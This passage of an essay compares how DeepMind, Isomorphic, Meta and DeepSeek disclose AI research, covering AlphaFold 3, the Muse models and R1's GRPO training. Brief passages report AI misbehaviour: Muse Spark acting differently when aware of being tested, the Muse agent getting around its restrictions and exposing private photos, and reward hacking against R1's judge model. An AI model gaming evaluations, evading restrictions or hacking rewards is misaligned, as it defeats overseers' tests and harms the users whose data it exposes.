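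Dean left that same month, on the day Hassabis stepped down as chief executive. Hassabis became chief scientist of Alphabet. The Financial Times described the changes as a move from London's culture of scientific research towards a business built on AI products, according to Insider.gr's *Google*. Kavukcuoglu, who now runs DeepMind, told the newspaper in November that being at the frontier was "priority zero", as Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* reports. He was talking about strategy in general, but a lab with that priority is unlikely to publish its best methods sooner.

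Google still publishes work that does little harm to its competitive position. In September it launched the DeepMind Institute, whose first essays cover subjects such as economic policy for AGI and global access to the technology (Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, DeepMind Launch Institute To Examine Artificial General Intelligence, Says Report*). In October it published an account of an error in training one of its Gemini models.

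The public learned of the 2025 controls only because researchers talked to a newspaper, which may have put some of them at legal risk. In October 2026, two researchers who had resigned drew attention to a clause in British DeepMind contracts that forbids staff from ever criticising Google. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that a Google executive then told staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google also stopped applying it to new employees after they leave, but did not change existing contracts. British law protects some public-interest disclosures regardless of what a contract says, but a complaint that managers blocked an ordinary research paper might not qualify.

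### AlphaFold 3 without its code

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she could hardly imagine DeepMind releasing a project as important as AlphaFold so readily under the 2025 rules. DeepMind had already begun to share AlphaFold less freely.

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the order of the molecules. DeepMind published it in *Nature* in 2021 with its code and weights, and other scientists adapted it to design new proteins and to predict how proteins fit together. They also studied what it had learned. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University and colleagues built a version called OpenFold that they could retrain. Even when they trained it only on proteins containing one common structure, the spiral alpha helix, it could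 still roughly predict another, the flat beta sheet.

AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs. DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a company set up in 2021 to apply DeepMind's research to drug discovery. In a *Nature* paper published on 8 May 2024, the companies described the network and provided pseudocode, an outline of each algorithm that a programmer still has to turn into working software. They withheld the code and the weights. Scientists could use the model for non-commercial work on a free website, but they could choose small molecules only from a fixed list and, at first, make only ten predictions a day.

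In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, a letter to *Nature*'s editors, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues (2024) objected that nobody could properly test the AlphaFold 3 paper's claims. The website did not accept new drug-like molecules, although predicting how such molecules bind was one of the paper's main claims. Wankowicz and colleagues expected it would take months to turn the pseudocode into software that worked about as well. More than 1,050 people endorsed the letter.

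One of its authors, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, had reviewed the paper for *Nature*. He repeatedly asked for the code but did not get it. According to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, he told the editors that publishing without code would be a mistake, and they did not let him review the revised version.

Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, told Retraction Watch that the journal allows exceptions to its policy on sharing code (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024). She said it considers "the potential implications for biosecurity", among other factors, and works with authors on alternatives such as pseudocode.

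DeepMind's account gives little support to the biosecurity explanation. Jumper said that DeepMind and Isomorphic had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed the small added risk. Those experts may have been thinking of the restricted website. But after the letter had collected over 500 signatures, the companies promised to release the weights to academics within six months, which would be odd if they had withheld the weights mainly because of the danger. DeepMind had originally said that the website balanced access for researchers with protecting commercial interests, according to a *Nature* news report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*.

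*Nature* made a better argument in an editorial later that month. It pointed out that private companies fund most of the world's research and don't publish most of it in peer-reviewed journals, so journals should work with companies to publish more of it. If a journal insists on code, a company may keep the work to itself. AlQuraishi replied that *Nature* was applying a double standard, because it expects academics to provide their code, and that this could lower standards across the field. Wankowicz and colleagues thought the companies had disclosed enough for an announcement on their own website, but not enough for a scientific paper.

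The companies' promise suggests that *Nature* could have asked for more. Within weeks of publication, they agreed under public pressure to release the code, so they might well have agreed to the same terms beforehand to get into the journal.

### The release and the rebuilds

DeepMind released the code on 11 November 2024, six months after the paper. Anyone can download it for non-commercial use. The weights have tighter conditions. Terms quoted in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) limit the weights and the resulting predictions to non-commercial use by or for organisations such as universities, non-profits and government bodies. Researchers had to apply for the weights and wait two or three days for approval, according to Goddard's *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (2024).

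By then, several groups had used the paper to build their own versions, and others followed:

- August 2024: HelixFold3, from the Chinese technology company Baidu
- September 2024: Chai-1, from the San Francisco start-up Chai Discovery
- September 2024: a version from Ligo Biosciences
- November 2024: Boltz-1, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT)
- June 2025: Boltz-2, also from MIT
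- October 2025: a preview of OpenFold3, from AlQuraishi's group and its partners

The early versions also had drawbacks. BiopharmaTrend's *AlphaFold3 Goes Open Source* notes that Chai-1's website had restrictions similar to DeepMind's, while Ligo's version was unrestricted but could do only part of what AlphaFold 3 could.

The delay hampered large-scale studies the most. DeepMind soon raised the limit to 20 predictions a day, but at that rate a researcher who wanted to test one drug against each of the roughly 20,000 human proteins would need 1,000 days. A reader of Retraction Watch pointed out that a dozen students with their own accounts could run about 7,000 predictions a month, which would cut the time to three months. They still could not have tested a drug that was not on the list. But a biologist interested in one or two proteins lost very little and got a tool that needed no programming.

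It also meant that several groups spent money and computing power rebuilding something that already existed. That was harder for academics than for companies. Baidu needed less than four months, but AlQuraishi's group, which began work on its version in May 2024, took about 17 months to release a preview. Some of the work did add new abilities, such as Boltz-2's prediction of how strongly a drug will bind to a protein.

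The ban on commercial use, which continued after the code came out, benefited DeepMind and Isomorphic more than the delay did. Isomorphic designs drugs and has agreements with Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson that could be worth billions of pounds. A drug company that could run AlphaFold 3 on its own molecules would have had less reason to pay Isomorphic. But others used the published method to build substitutes, and by early 2026 these had come close to matching AlphaFold 3, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’*. Publishing the method therefore did more to reduce Isomorphic's lead than releasing the code six months later did.

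### A successor with no method paper

Isomorphic disclosed much less about its next system. On 10 February 2026 it announced IsoDDE, a set of models for designing drugs, in a 27-page technical report. The report gives test results, including that IsoDDE predicted how strongly drugs bind better than Boltz-2 did, but says little about how to achieve them. Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, said the models were "profoundly different" from other groups' and that the company had no plans to reveal how they work.

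| | AlphaFold 2, 2021 | AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | AlphaFold 3, November 2024 | IsoDDE, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | published in detail | published, with pseudocode | as in May | withheld |
| Code | released | withheld | released | withheld |
| Weights | released | withheld | academics, on request | withheld |
| Commercial use by outsiders | yes (weights from 2022) | no | no | through partnerships |

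Isomorphic described IsoDDE in a company report, the format that Wankowicz and colleagues had considered appropriate for this level of disclosure. It did not use a journal's authority to support claims that readers can't check, but scientists have learned far less from IsoDDE than from AlphaFold 3. *Nature* had warned of this outcome in its editorial, although the protest may have had nothing to do with it. Isomorphic had large drug contracts, which gave it good reason to keep its method secret anyway, especially after seeing how quickly others had rebuilt AlphaFold 3.

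Rivals can still make some use of the results alone. AlQuraishi was most impressed that IsoDDE made good predictions for molecules very unlike those in its training data, and he concluded that Isomorphic had probably found something new. Outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came from better algorithms or from private data. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubts that private data mattered much, because his own team is still making progress with public data. He called IsoDDE "a new baseline to match — but also to pass".

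### Whether the retreat shows in the number of papers

If companies are publishing less, their share of conference papers should fall. Coakley and colleagues found such a fall in 56,800 papers from five conferences, after a peak between 2018 and 2021. The fall began before Dean's order of February 2023, so that order can't have started it.

A smaller share also doesn't necessarily mean fewer papers, because the conferences were growing quickly. If companies contributed to 300 papers out of 1,000 in one year and 500 out of 2,000 in a later one, their share would fall from 30% to 25% while their output grew by two-thirds. Coakley and colleagues count any paper with at least one company author as a company paper, so a university project with a single Google collaborator counts the same as one done entirely at Google. They did not break the figures down by company.

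They compared the documentation in academic and company papers for each conference and year on seven items, such as whether the authors shared code or described their hardware. Academic papers usually did better until 2017, and company papers have usually done better since. Over the whole decade, company papers did better in 200 comparisons and academic papers in 177, a difference that could be due to chance. The language model that classified the papers checked only whether the text mentioned each item, so a link to incomplete code counted as much as a link to a working program.

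Google's 2023 policy would tend to produce well-documented papers, because a company has less reason to hide code for something already in its products. But company papers began to improve five years before the policy, so other causes must have mattered too.

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and their colleagues (2025) looked at funding instead of authorship. They searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% of the company-funded ones were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. The researchers suggest that large technology companies may be moving to their own channels because they no longer need conferences to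 get attention.

Their figures are a lower bound because researchers employed by a company may not think to thank it for funding. The figures also include university work that a company only supported, and omit NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, because it was missing from the database. Most importantly, the data end in 2022, just before Google changed its policy.

Even a current count of papers could easily miss the kind of retreat that DeepMind's researchers describe. If a lab finishes 300 papers a year and starts delaying each one by six months, it will publish 150 in the first year and 300 in every later year, so the count drops only once. If the lab instead blocks its ten most valuable papers each year, its output falls by about 3%. DeepMind can therefore truthfully say that it publishes hundreds of papers even if its researchers are right that the important ones are missing.

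A company's disclosures about its best models are a better guide. In 2017 Google published the size, training data and training time of its best translation model, along with the code. By 2026 it no longer disclosed these details for some of its largest systems, according to Stanford HAI's AI Index.

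## Meta: open research at a consumer platform company

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, kept explaining how it built its best models after OpenAI had stopped. In July 2024 it published a long paper on Llama 3, its family of language models. The paper gave the size of the largest model (405 billion parameters), the amount of text and computing that went into it, and how engineers divided the work among 16,000 chips. It also reported 466 interruptions in 54 days, many caused by faulty hardware. In April 2026 Meta announced a new model, Muse Spark, without giving its size, its training data or the computing it took. By then Meta was preparing to sell access to its models, although its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said in 2024 that this was not its business.

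### FAIR and LeCun's case for publishing

Meta, then called Facebook, opened an AI research laboratory in December 2013. It hired Yann LeCun to run the laboratory and let him keep his post as a professor at New York University. LeCun had helped develop the neural networks that recognise images. The laboratory became known as FAIR, now short for Fundamental AI Research.

LeCun argued for publishing on the grounds that good scientists would not join a company that kept their work secret, and that outside critics catch errors that colleagues miss. He also said that no company employs most of the people who have good ideas, so a laboratory does better in a field where everyone shares. In a dispute with Elon Musk on social media in May 2024, he went further and said that research is not science unless it is published, because otherwise nobody else can reproduce it. He added that engineers can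 build impressive things in secret, but that they rely on years of published work.

That last point is a strong reason for the field as a whole to publish, but a much weaker one for a single company, which can read everyone else's papers without publishing its own research. LeCun's point about recruiting does apply to a single company.

FAIR's most useful contribution to the field was probably PyTorch, a toolkit for building and training neural networks that it released in 2017. OpenAI adopted it as its standard in 2020. As PyTorch spread, Meta could hire people who already knew its tools. Outside programmers fixed and extended the software, and chip makers had a reason to make their products run it well. OpenAI got these benefits too, but it was not competing with Facebook for advertising.

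FAIR shared ideas more freely than finished models. According to Meta's *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale* (2024), FAIR published a method in April 2024 for training a language model to predict several future words at once instead of only the next one. Two months later it released models trained this way, but only for non-commercial research. The Chinese lab DeepSeek adapted the method for a model it released that December. FAIR also released AudioSeal, which hides a marker in AI-generated speech that a detector can find later. Such a tool does little good unless other companies use it, so Meta had to share it to get much value from it.

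### Giving away the complement

Cheap petrol helps car makers because people who can afford to drive more buy more cars. In 2002 the programmer Joel Spolsky described how companies use this effect by trying to make the complements of their own products as cheap as possible. AI tools are a complement to a social network. People who can easily make pictures and videos post more of them, and a small shop that can generate an advertisement in a minute may buy more advertising. Meta gains even if another company supplies the tool.

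Zuckerberg made a related argument in a public letter in July 2024, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He also did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed AI, as it already depended on Apple's phones. He added that Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its server and data centre designs, because suppliers standardised on them. He thought competition was so close that releasing any one model would not give away much of a lead.

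Zuckerberg's letter was mainly about releasing weights, but the same reasoning applies to publishing methods. Meta published the Llama 3 paper on the same day. Critics mostly raised safety concerns. Time reported warnings from AI safety researchers that openly released models had already led to harms such as deepfakes and might lead to worse. Time also called the letter "a deft political move".

Meta had not planned all of this from the start. As *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* recounts, Meta published the code and training details of the first Llama in February 2023 but gave the weights only to approved applicants. Someone leaked them within about a week, and Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down. It made the weights of Llama 2 openly available that July, but the licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission, which kept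 the largest rival platforms from using the model freely.

Open models have made AI cheaper. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* cites two studies in which they cost 70–90% less to use than closed models of equal ability. Lower prices help a company that uses models to sell other products but hurt one that sells the models themselves.

The trade-off comes down to four amounts. A firm gains from publishing when

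R + I + C > L

where R is the value of easier recruiting, I is the value of improvements that outsiders make, C is the gain from cheaper complements, and L is what the firm loses to imitators.

Suppose an advertising platform sells $200 billion of advertising a year and $0.5 billion of access to its models, while a lab sells $20 billion of model access and no advertising. Both have developed the same training method and are deciding whether to publish it. Publishing would raise the platform's advertising sales by 0.05%, because cheaper AI tools bring in more posts and advertisers. It would also reduce either firm's model sales by 2%. The numbers are invented, and sales are counted as profit to keep the arithmetic simple.

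| Yearly effect of publishing | Advertising platform | Lab selling model access |
|---|---|---|
| Easier recruiting (R) | +$20 million | +$20 million |
| Outside improvements (I) | +$30 million | +$30 million |
| Cheaper complements (C) | +$100 million | 0 |
| Sales lost to imitators (L) | −$10 million | −$400 million |
| Total | +$140 million | −$350 million |

The platform should publish and the lab should not, although they have the same method and value recruits equally. But if the platform's model sales grew to $7.5 billion, it would lose $150 million to imitators and only break even by publishing. It would also lose the whole gain from publishing if imitators used the method to build a product that drew away 0.07% of its advertising revenue. Publishing therefore benefits the platform only while it sells few models and imitators do not compete for its audience.

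### Where the revenue comes from

Advertising still brings in nearly all of Meta's revenue. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026. It showed 10% more advertisements than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each, so its advertising revenue must have grown by about 25%, from $50.1 billion to roughly $63 billion, or 97% of total revenue. In its results for the previous quarter, Meta (2026) listed reliance on advertising among its risks.

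Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a broader business than Meta. In the third quarter of 2025 it took in $102.3 billion, including $15.2 billion from cloud computing, according to Fortune (2025). Advertising brought in about $74 billion, or 72%. Google Cloud sells access to Gemini models along with storage and computing, so a rival that copied Google's methods could take some of its cloud revenue.

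OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their revenue from their models, but they have different customers. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 70% of OpenAI's recurring revenue came from consumers using ChatGPT. Reuters reported the same month that businesses supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue. *Meta Sparks A Price War* calls advertising a structural advantage for Meta and Google, because they can subsidise their models with advertising revenue while other labs depend on subscriptions and access fees.

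| | Advertising platform | Lab that sells its models |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | advertisers, who want to reach users | people and companies that use the model |
| What counts as success | a large audience, more advertisements shown, higher prices for them | a model good enough that customers choose it over a rival's |
| Time horizon | quick returns from better advertising, with long-term research paid for out of profits | investors pay for a distant goal, while sales depend on the next model |
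| Cost of a leaked method | small, unless a rival uses it to attract the same audience | a shorter lead and lower prices |

Meta's profits do not make its research programme secure. DeepMind needed a patient funder because its goal was distant. FAIR had a rich funder in Meta, but Meta could sell advertising without FAIR's most speculative work. In October 2026, Meta told investors that its AI spending was already bringing in substantial extra advertising revenue, but that investments in its newer AI division would take longer to pay off.

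### The retreat of 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta put all its AI work under a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, headed by Alexandr Wang. Wang had joined as part of Meta's $14 billion deal for a stake in his company, Scale AI. Hindustan Times' *Meet TBD Lab, Meta's Superintelligence SWAT Team* reported that Meta offered some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars over several years, and in at least two cases $1 billion. It had hired at least 18 people from OpenAI, which by then published little about its best models. Meta evidently relied largely on money to recruit researchers like these, whereas FAIR had once attracted researchers with the freedom to publish.

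In *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter published by Meta on 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg still wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as widely as possible. But he expected it to raise "novel safety concerns". He wrote that Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source", though he did not mention research papers.

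That October, Meta cut about 600 jobs from the new division, including some at FAIR, but spared the team building its next large model. The Information reported the same month that FAIR's researchers now had to pass an extra review before publishing, and that LeCun had considered resigning partly because of it. He announced in November that he was leaving, partly because he wanted to work on systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He had long argued that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. Zuckerberg, by contrast, said on a call with investors that autumn that he was very focused on making Meta the leading frontier AI lab (Meta, 2025).

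### What Meta published about the Muse models

The Decoder described Muse Spark as Meta's first frontier model and its first without open weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reported that the company's new training procedure could match the ability of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. It attributed the reduction to better network design, optimisation and data selection, but did not explain any of them.

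Here Meta published a result without the method. Rivals learned that Meta had found large efficiency gains and roughly where to look for them. They could not tell how much of the improvement came from new ideas and how much from fixing whatever had made Llama 4 inefficient. Meta also said that Muse Spark was much more efficient than the leading base models available for comparison, which suggests that the gain did not come only from a weak starting point.

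Meta was more open about one awkward safety finding. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested a version of Muse Spark from shortly before its launch. The model showed awareness of being tested at a higher rate than any other Apollo had observed, and it sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because of the test. Meta's follow-up found early signs that this awareness changed the model's behaviour on a few alignment tests. Meta decided that the problem did not justify delaying the launch, but it published the result, which other developers could use to question their own tests.

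The public learned less from Meta about the failures of the Muse agent, an assistant that can send emails and make purchases. When Meta launched it in September 2026, it described safeguards such as a second agent that monitors planned actions. *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (Khaleej Times, 2026), a Reuters report based on employees' internal posts, describes a test in which the agent got around its restrictions and exposed someone's private photos after being asked to identify the toys at a child's birthday party. Meta had delayed the launch since April to improve security, and said the agent now met its minimum standard.

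In October, Meta began selling access to its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, before publishing the full safety report. Meta promised in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) that the report would be available soon.

### Sales or safety

Safety is a reasonable explanation for keeping Muse Spark's weights private in April. Meta found that the model stayed within safe limits, but only as Meta planned to offer it, behind its own filters. Those filters and the model's training both contributed to its refusal of dangerous requests about biological and chemical weapons. Both protections would be much weaker once outsiders had the weights.

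Meta's next moves fit a commercial explanation better. In July 2026 it began charging businesses for access to Muse Spark 1.1, the first of its models it had charged for, according to Quartz (2026). The price was $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, which Zuckerberg put at about a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for comparable models. On 15 October Meta released the weights of an 816-billion-parameter version of Muse Spark, as CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reported. That same month it was selling the stronger Muse Wonder, so it no longer needed to sell Muse Spark as its best model.

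Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave the open version extra safety training because others can modify it and run it themselves. Such training does not permanently remove a capability, but Meta evidently considered the remaining risk acceptable six months after keeping the first version closed.

Zuckerberg's own arguments changed too. In 2024 he observed that competition was close and concluded that a company would lose little by giving away a model. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026, he wrote that AI companies copy one another's innovations "within months", and this time concluded that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He was arguing against government rules that would delay American releases, but a company that values two months so highly also has a strong reason to keep its training methods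 to itself. When competition is close, a company that sells models has much more to lose from openness than one that only uses them.

In April 2024, Mark Zuckerberg had already given two reasons Meta might stop releasing its models. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if the model itself became the product, giving it away would be harder to justify because Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity. He did not think Meta had reached that point. He also said Meta would stop releasing models if they became too dangerous.

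The timing complicates the commercial explanation. Zuckerberg wrote the cautious letter of July 2025 a year before Meta charged anyone for a model, and even in late 2026 nearly all its revenue came from advertising. Meta had no model sales to protect when he wrote it, but it may well have been protecting sales it hoped to make. It expects capital spending of $135–145 billion in 2026, mostly for AI, and in the third quarter it spent $2.1 billion more cash than it brought in. KSL's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* describes subscriptions as a potentially lucrative way to earn some of that back.

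The August letter also weakens the safety explanation, because in it Zuckerberg argued that restricting AI is itself dangerous. He wrote that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, but that justice would be fairer if everyone had one. He thought the greatest danger was labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves. He promised to "resume releasing some open source models" and gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases.

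These promises concern who can use a model, and the letter contains no commitment to publish training methods. It defends distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, on the principle that people may learn from anything they can observe. This principle would help Meta learn from rivals that publish nothing, and help rivals learn from Meta.

Meta may also have simpler motives. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that Meta renewed its interest in open models partly to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A company that is behind gets more attention from giving a model away than from selling it. That would also explain why Meta became more open again in August 2026, although its sales plans and the dangers remained.

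### When labs sell advertising and platforms sell models

A sceptic could say that the contrast between platforms and labs no longer means much. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and began in February with adults in the United States who used the free version or the cheapest subscription. It said that advertisers would not influence the answers. Anthropic said that its assistant, Claude, would stay free of advertising. Meta sells subscriptions to the Muse agent for $20 and $100 a month, alongside a free version. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta has promised to keep conversations with Muse away from advertising. PPC Land, a trade publication, found no mention of advertising in the 6,542 words of Zuckerberg's August letter.

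Advertising in ChatGPT gives OpenAI no new reason to publish, although AI labs and consumer platforms have clearly become more alike. People open ChatGPT to use the model. If a rival copies OpenAI's methods and builds a better assistant, users can leave, and the advertising revenue will go with them. People use Facebook and WhatsApp largely because their friends and relatives do, and a competitor can't copy that from a published training method. Meta could therefore publish its AI research with little risk to its advertising revenue.

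This also helps explain why Google tightened its publication rules even though most of its revenue comes from advertising. Someone who gets an answer from a rival's chatbot may not search on Google, so chatbots can take away the audience that Google's advertisers pay for.

Meta is moving towards Google's position. People choose the Muse agent for what it can do, so they could switch to a better agent from another company. *Life After Llama* interprets the closed release of Muse Spark as a step towards competing for business customers, who can also switch. But in late 2026, losing every customer for its models would still have left Meta with about 97% of its revenue, while the same loss would have ruined OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta can therefore afford to release the weights of a recent model, but it has much less reason to explain how it trained the next one.

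## DeepSeek: published methods and the race between labs

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab funded by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 and explained how it had trained the model. OpenAI had announced a similar model four months earlier but kept the method secret. Within days, other groups were applying DeepSeek's method. R1 therefore shows what a rival gains from a method paper. It also tests the fear that open methods leave labs so evenly matched that none can be careful without falling behind.

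### What OpenAI revealed about o1

OpenAI announced its o1 model on 12 September 2024. Before answering a question, o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, and that the model's scores kept rising with more computing power for this training or more time to reason. It did not say how it rewarded the model or which problems it used.

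OpenAI also showed users only a summary of the reasoning, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. A rival with the full text could have trained its own model to imitate it. Even so, rivals learned from the announcement that this kind of training worked well enough to justify a large investment.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. According to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025), R1 powered the first consumer chatbot to show its full reasoning. DeepSeek's app briefly overtook ChatGPT in Apple's app store, and Nvidia's shares fell by almost 20% a few days later.

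### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model that had so far only learned to predict text. It first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, purely by trial and error, without showing it any human examples of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a cycle that DeepSeek repeated thousands of times:

1. The model receives a question with a checkable answer, such as a competition problem in mathematics, and writes 16 separate answers.
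2. A program marks each answer. In mathematics, a correct final result earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. For code, the program runs a set of tests. The model also earns a reward for putting its reasoning between the required tags.
3. The program scores each answer relative to the other answers to the same question.
4. DeepSeek adjusts the model so that answers with positive scores become more likely and those with negative scores less likely. It limits the size of each adjustment, which keeps the training stable.

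The score in the third step is

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

where r is the answer's own reward. Suppose the model writes only four answers to a hard question and gets one right, and ignore the reward for format. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer scores 0.75/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one scores about −0.6. On an easier question with three right answers, each right answer scores only +0.6 and the wrong one scores −1.7. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a routine one. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

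DeepSeek calls this procedure group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and first published it in 2024. It simplifies PPO, an algorithm OpenAI researchers published in 2017. PPO normally needs a second network, about as large as the model, to estimate how well an answer is likely to turn out. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation. In DeepSeek's comparison on a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings but nearly matched it after careful tuning. By publishing PPO, OpenAI thus helped a competitor that did not yet exist.

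R1-Zero's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew much longer as it learned to check and revise its work, although nobody had shown it how. But they were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

To make R1 itself, DeepSeek added more stages. It first trained V3-Base on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then repeated the trial-and-error training with a small reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. Next, DeepSeek had the model answer many questions, kept about 600,000 correct and readable answers, added 200,000 examples of tasks such as writing and translation, and trained on the combined set. A last round of reinforcement learning covered both reasoning and general helpfulness.

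In that last round, a second model judged helpfulness, because no simple rule can grade an essay. DeepSeek used this judge only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps. With more steps, the model being trained learned to get higher scores from the judge without giving better answers, a problem known as reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of such methods, similarly explains the order of the stages by arguing that a model can safely learn from a fallible judge only once its reasoning is well established.

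A rival could learn from this that fixed rules were enough to mark answers in mathematics and code, and that the separate network was unnecessary. The January report also described two failed approaches, including a search method like AlphaZero's. Knowing about these failures could have saved another team months of work.

### The *Nature* version and the first rebuilds

The January report explained the method but left out many of the settings and most details of the data. DeepSeek published a fuller account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in *Nature* on 17 September 2025. *Nature*'s news team reported that eight experts had reviewed the paper. In response to their comments, DeepSeek toned down its humanlike descriptions of the model and added information about its training data and safety.

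The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* lists 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems and several other sets, as well as the number of training steps and the size of each adjustment. It also explains that R1 tends to reason as "I" partly because people rewrote some of its early examples in a conversational style that users find engaging. Readers of the January report could easily have thought the model developed this style by itself. DeepSeek warns that the style may lead people to trust the model too much.

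Guo and colleagues rated R1's safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, when used without DeepSeek's separate filters. They acknowledged that users could trick it into giving dangerous instructions, and that anyone with the weights could train away its safeguards. The weights had been public for eight months by then, so the peer review improved the public record but could not affect the decision to release them.

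The supplement put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, which assumes about 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips at $2 an hour. That excludes salaries, failed experiments and V3-Base, whose final training run had cost nearly $6 million by DeepSeek's own estimate. The figure still showed rivals that a lab with a good base model could add strong reasoning for about a twentieth of what that model had cost to train.

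Within four days of R1's release, a group at Berkeley reported one of the first partial copies. The group said it had used the same kind of training to teach a small model to check its own work on a number puzzle, for less than $30. The following week, Hugging Face announced a project to reconstruct the data and code that DeepSeek had not released.

Matching DeepSeek on harder problems took longer. In March 2025, researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University released DAPO, an open training system. When they applied plain GRPO to a 32-billion-parameter model, it scored 30 on the same American mathematics competition, compared with 47 for DeepSeek's model of that size. They complained that DeepSeek had left out key details. After making several improvements, they reached 50 with half as many training steps. By June, *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (2025)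 cited DAPO along with several new methods for shortening reasoning models' output.

The method paper let outsiders show within a week that the idea worked, but building a competitive version took about two months and additional research. None of these early projects rebuilt R1 at full size, which would have required a base model as strong as DeepSeek's.

### Why DeepSeek published

In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained why the company published its research. He thought secrecy protected a company only temporarily when technology was changing fast, since even OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He saw a team that had learned how to innovate as a company's lasting advantage, so he believed DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing papers. He also said engineers took satisfaction in seeing others follow their work,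 and he wanted China to contribute to the technology after years of benefiting from other countries' inventions.

Part of this is the familiar argument about recruiting. The rest resembles Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity, because Liang was betting that his team's skill would remain valuable after the results had leaked. High-Flyer's money also made the policy easier to afford, because DeepSeek, like DeepMind in its early years, did not have to depend on sales of its models.

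What a lab loses by being open depends on what it releases. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that Chinese companies gained trust and users around the world by publishing their weights and designs, but gave up revenue to do so. They lose revenue mainly by releasing the weights, because another company can then host the model and charge for it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Linux Foundation finding that closed providers took 96% of model revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, between May and September 2025. A lab that published a method but kept its weights private would lose less, although a rival could still use the method to compete with it.

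Other Chinese labs have since become more cautious with their weights. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* (2026) ("In a year and a half, over 60% of the AI models companies use became Chinese") reports that Moonshot AI gave Kimi K3 a stricter licence than Kimi K2, and that Alibaba restricted commercial use of its largest model.

### Bostrom's case for and against openness

In 2017 Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, asked whether the world would be better off if AI developers were more open, by which he mainly meant publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas promptly. His answer depended on how far ahead one looks and on who is being open.

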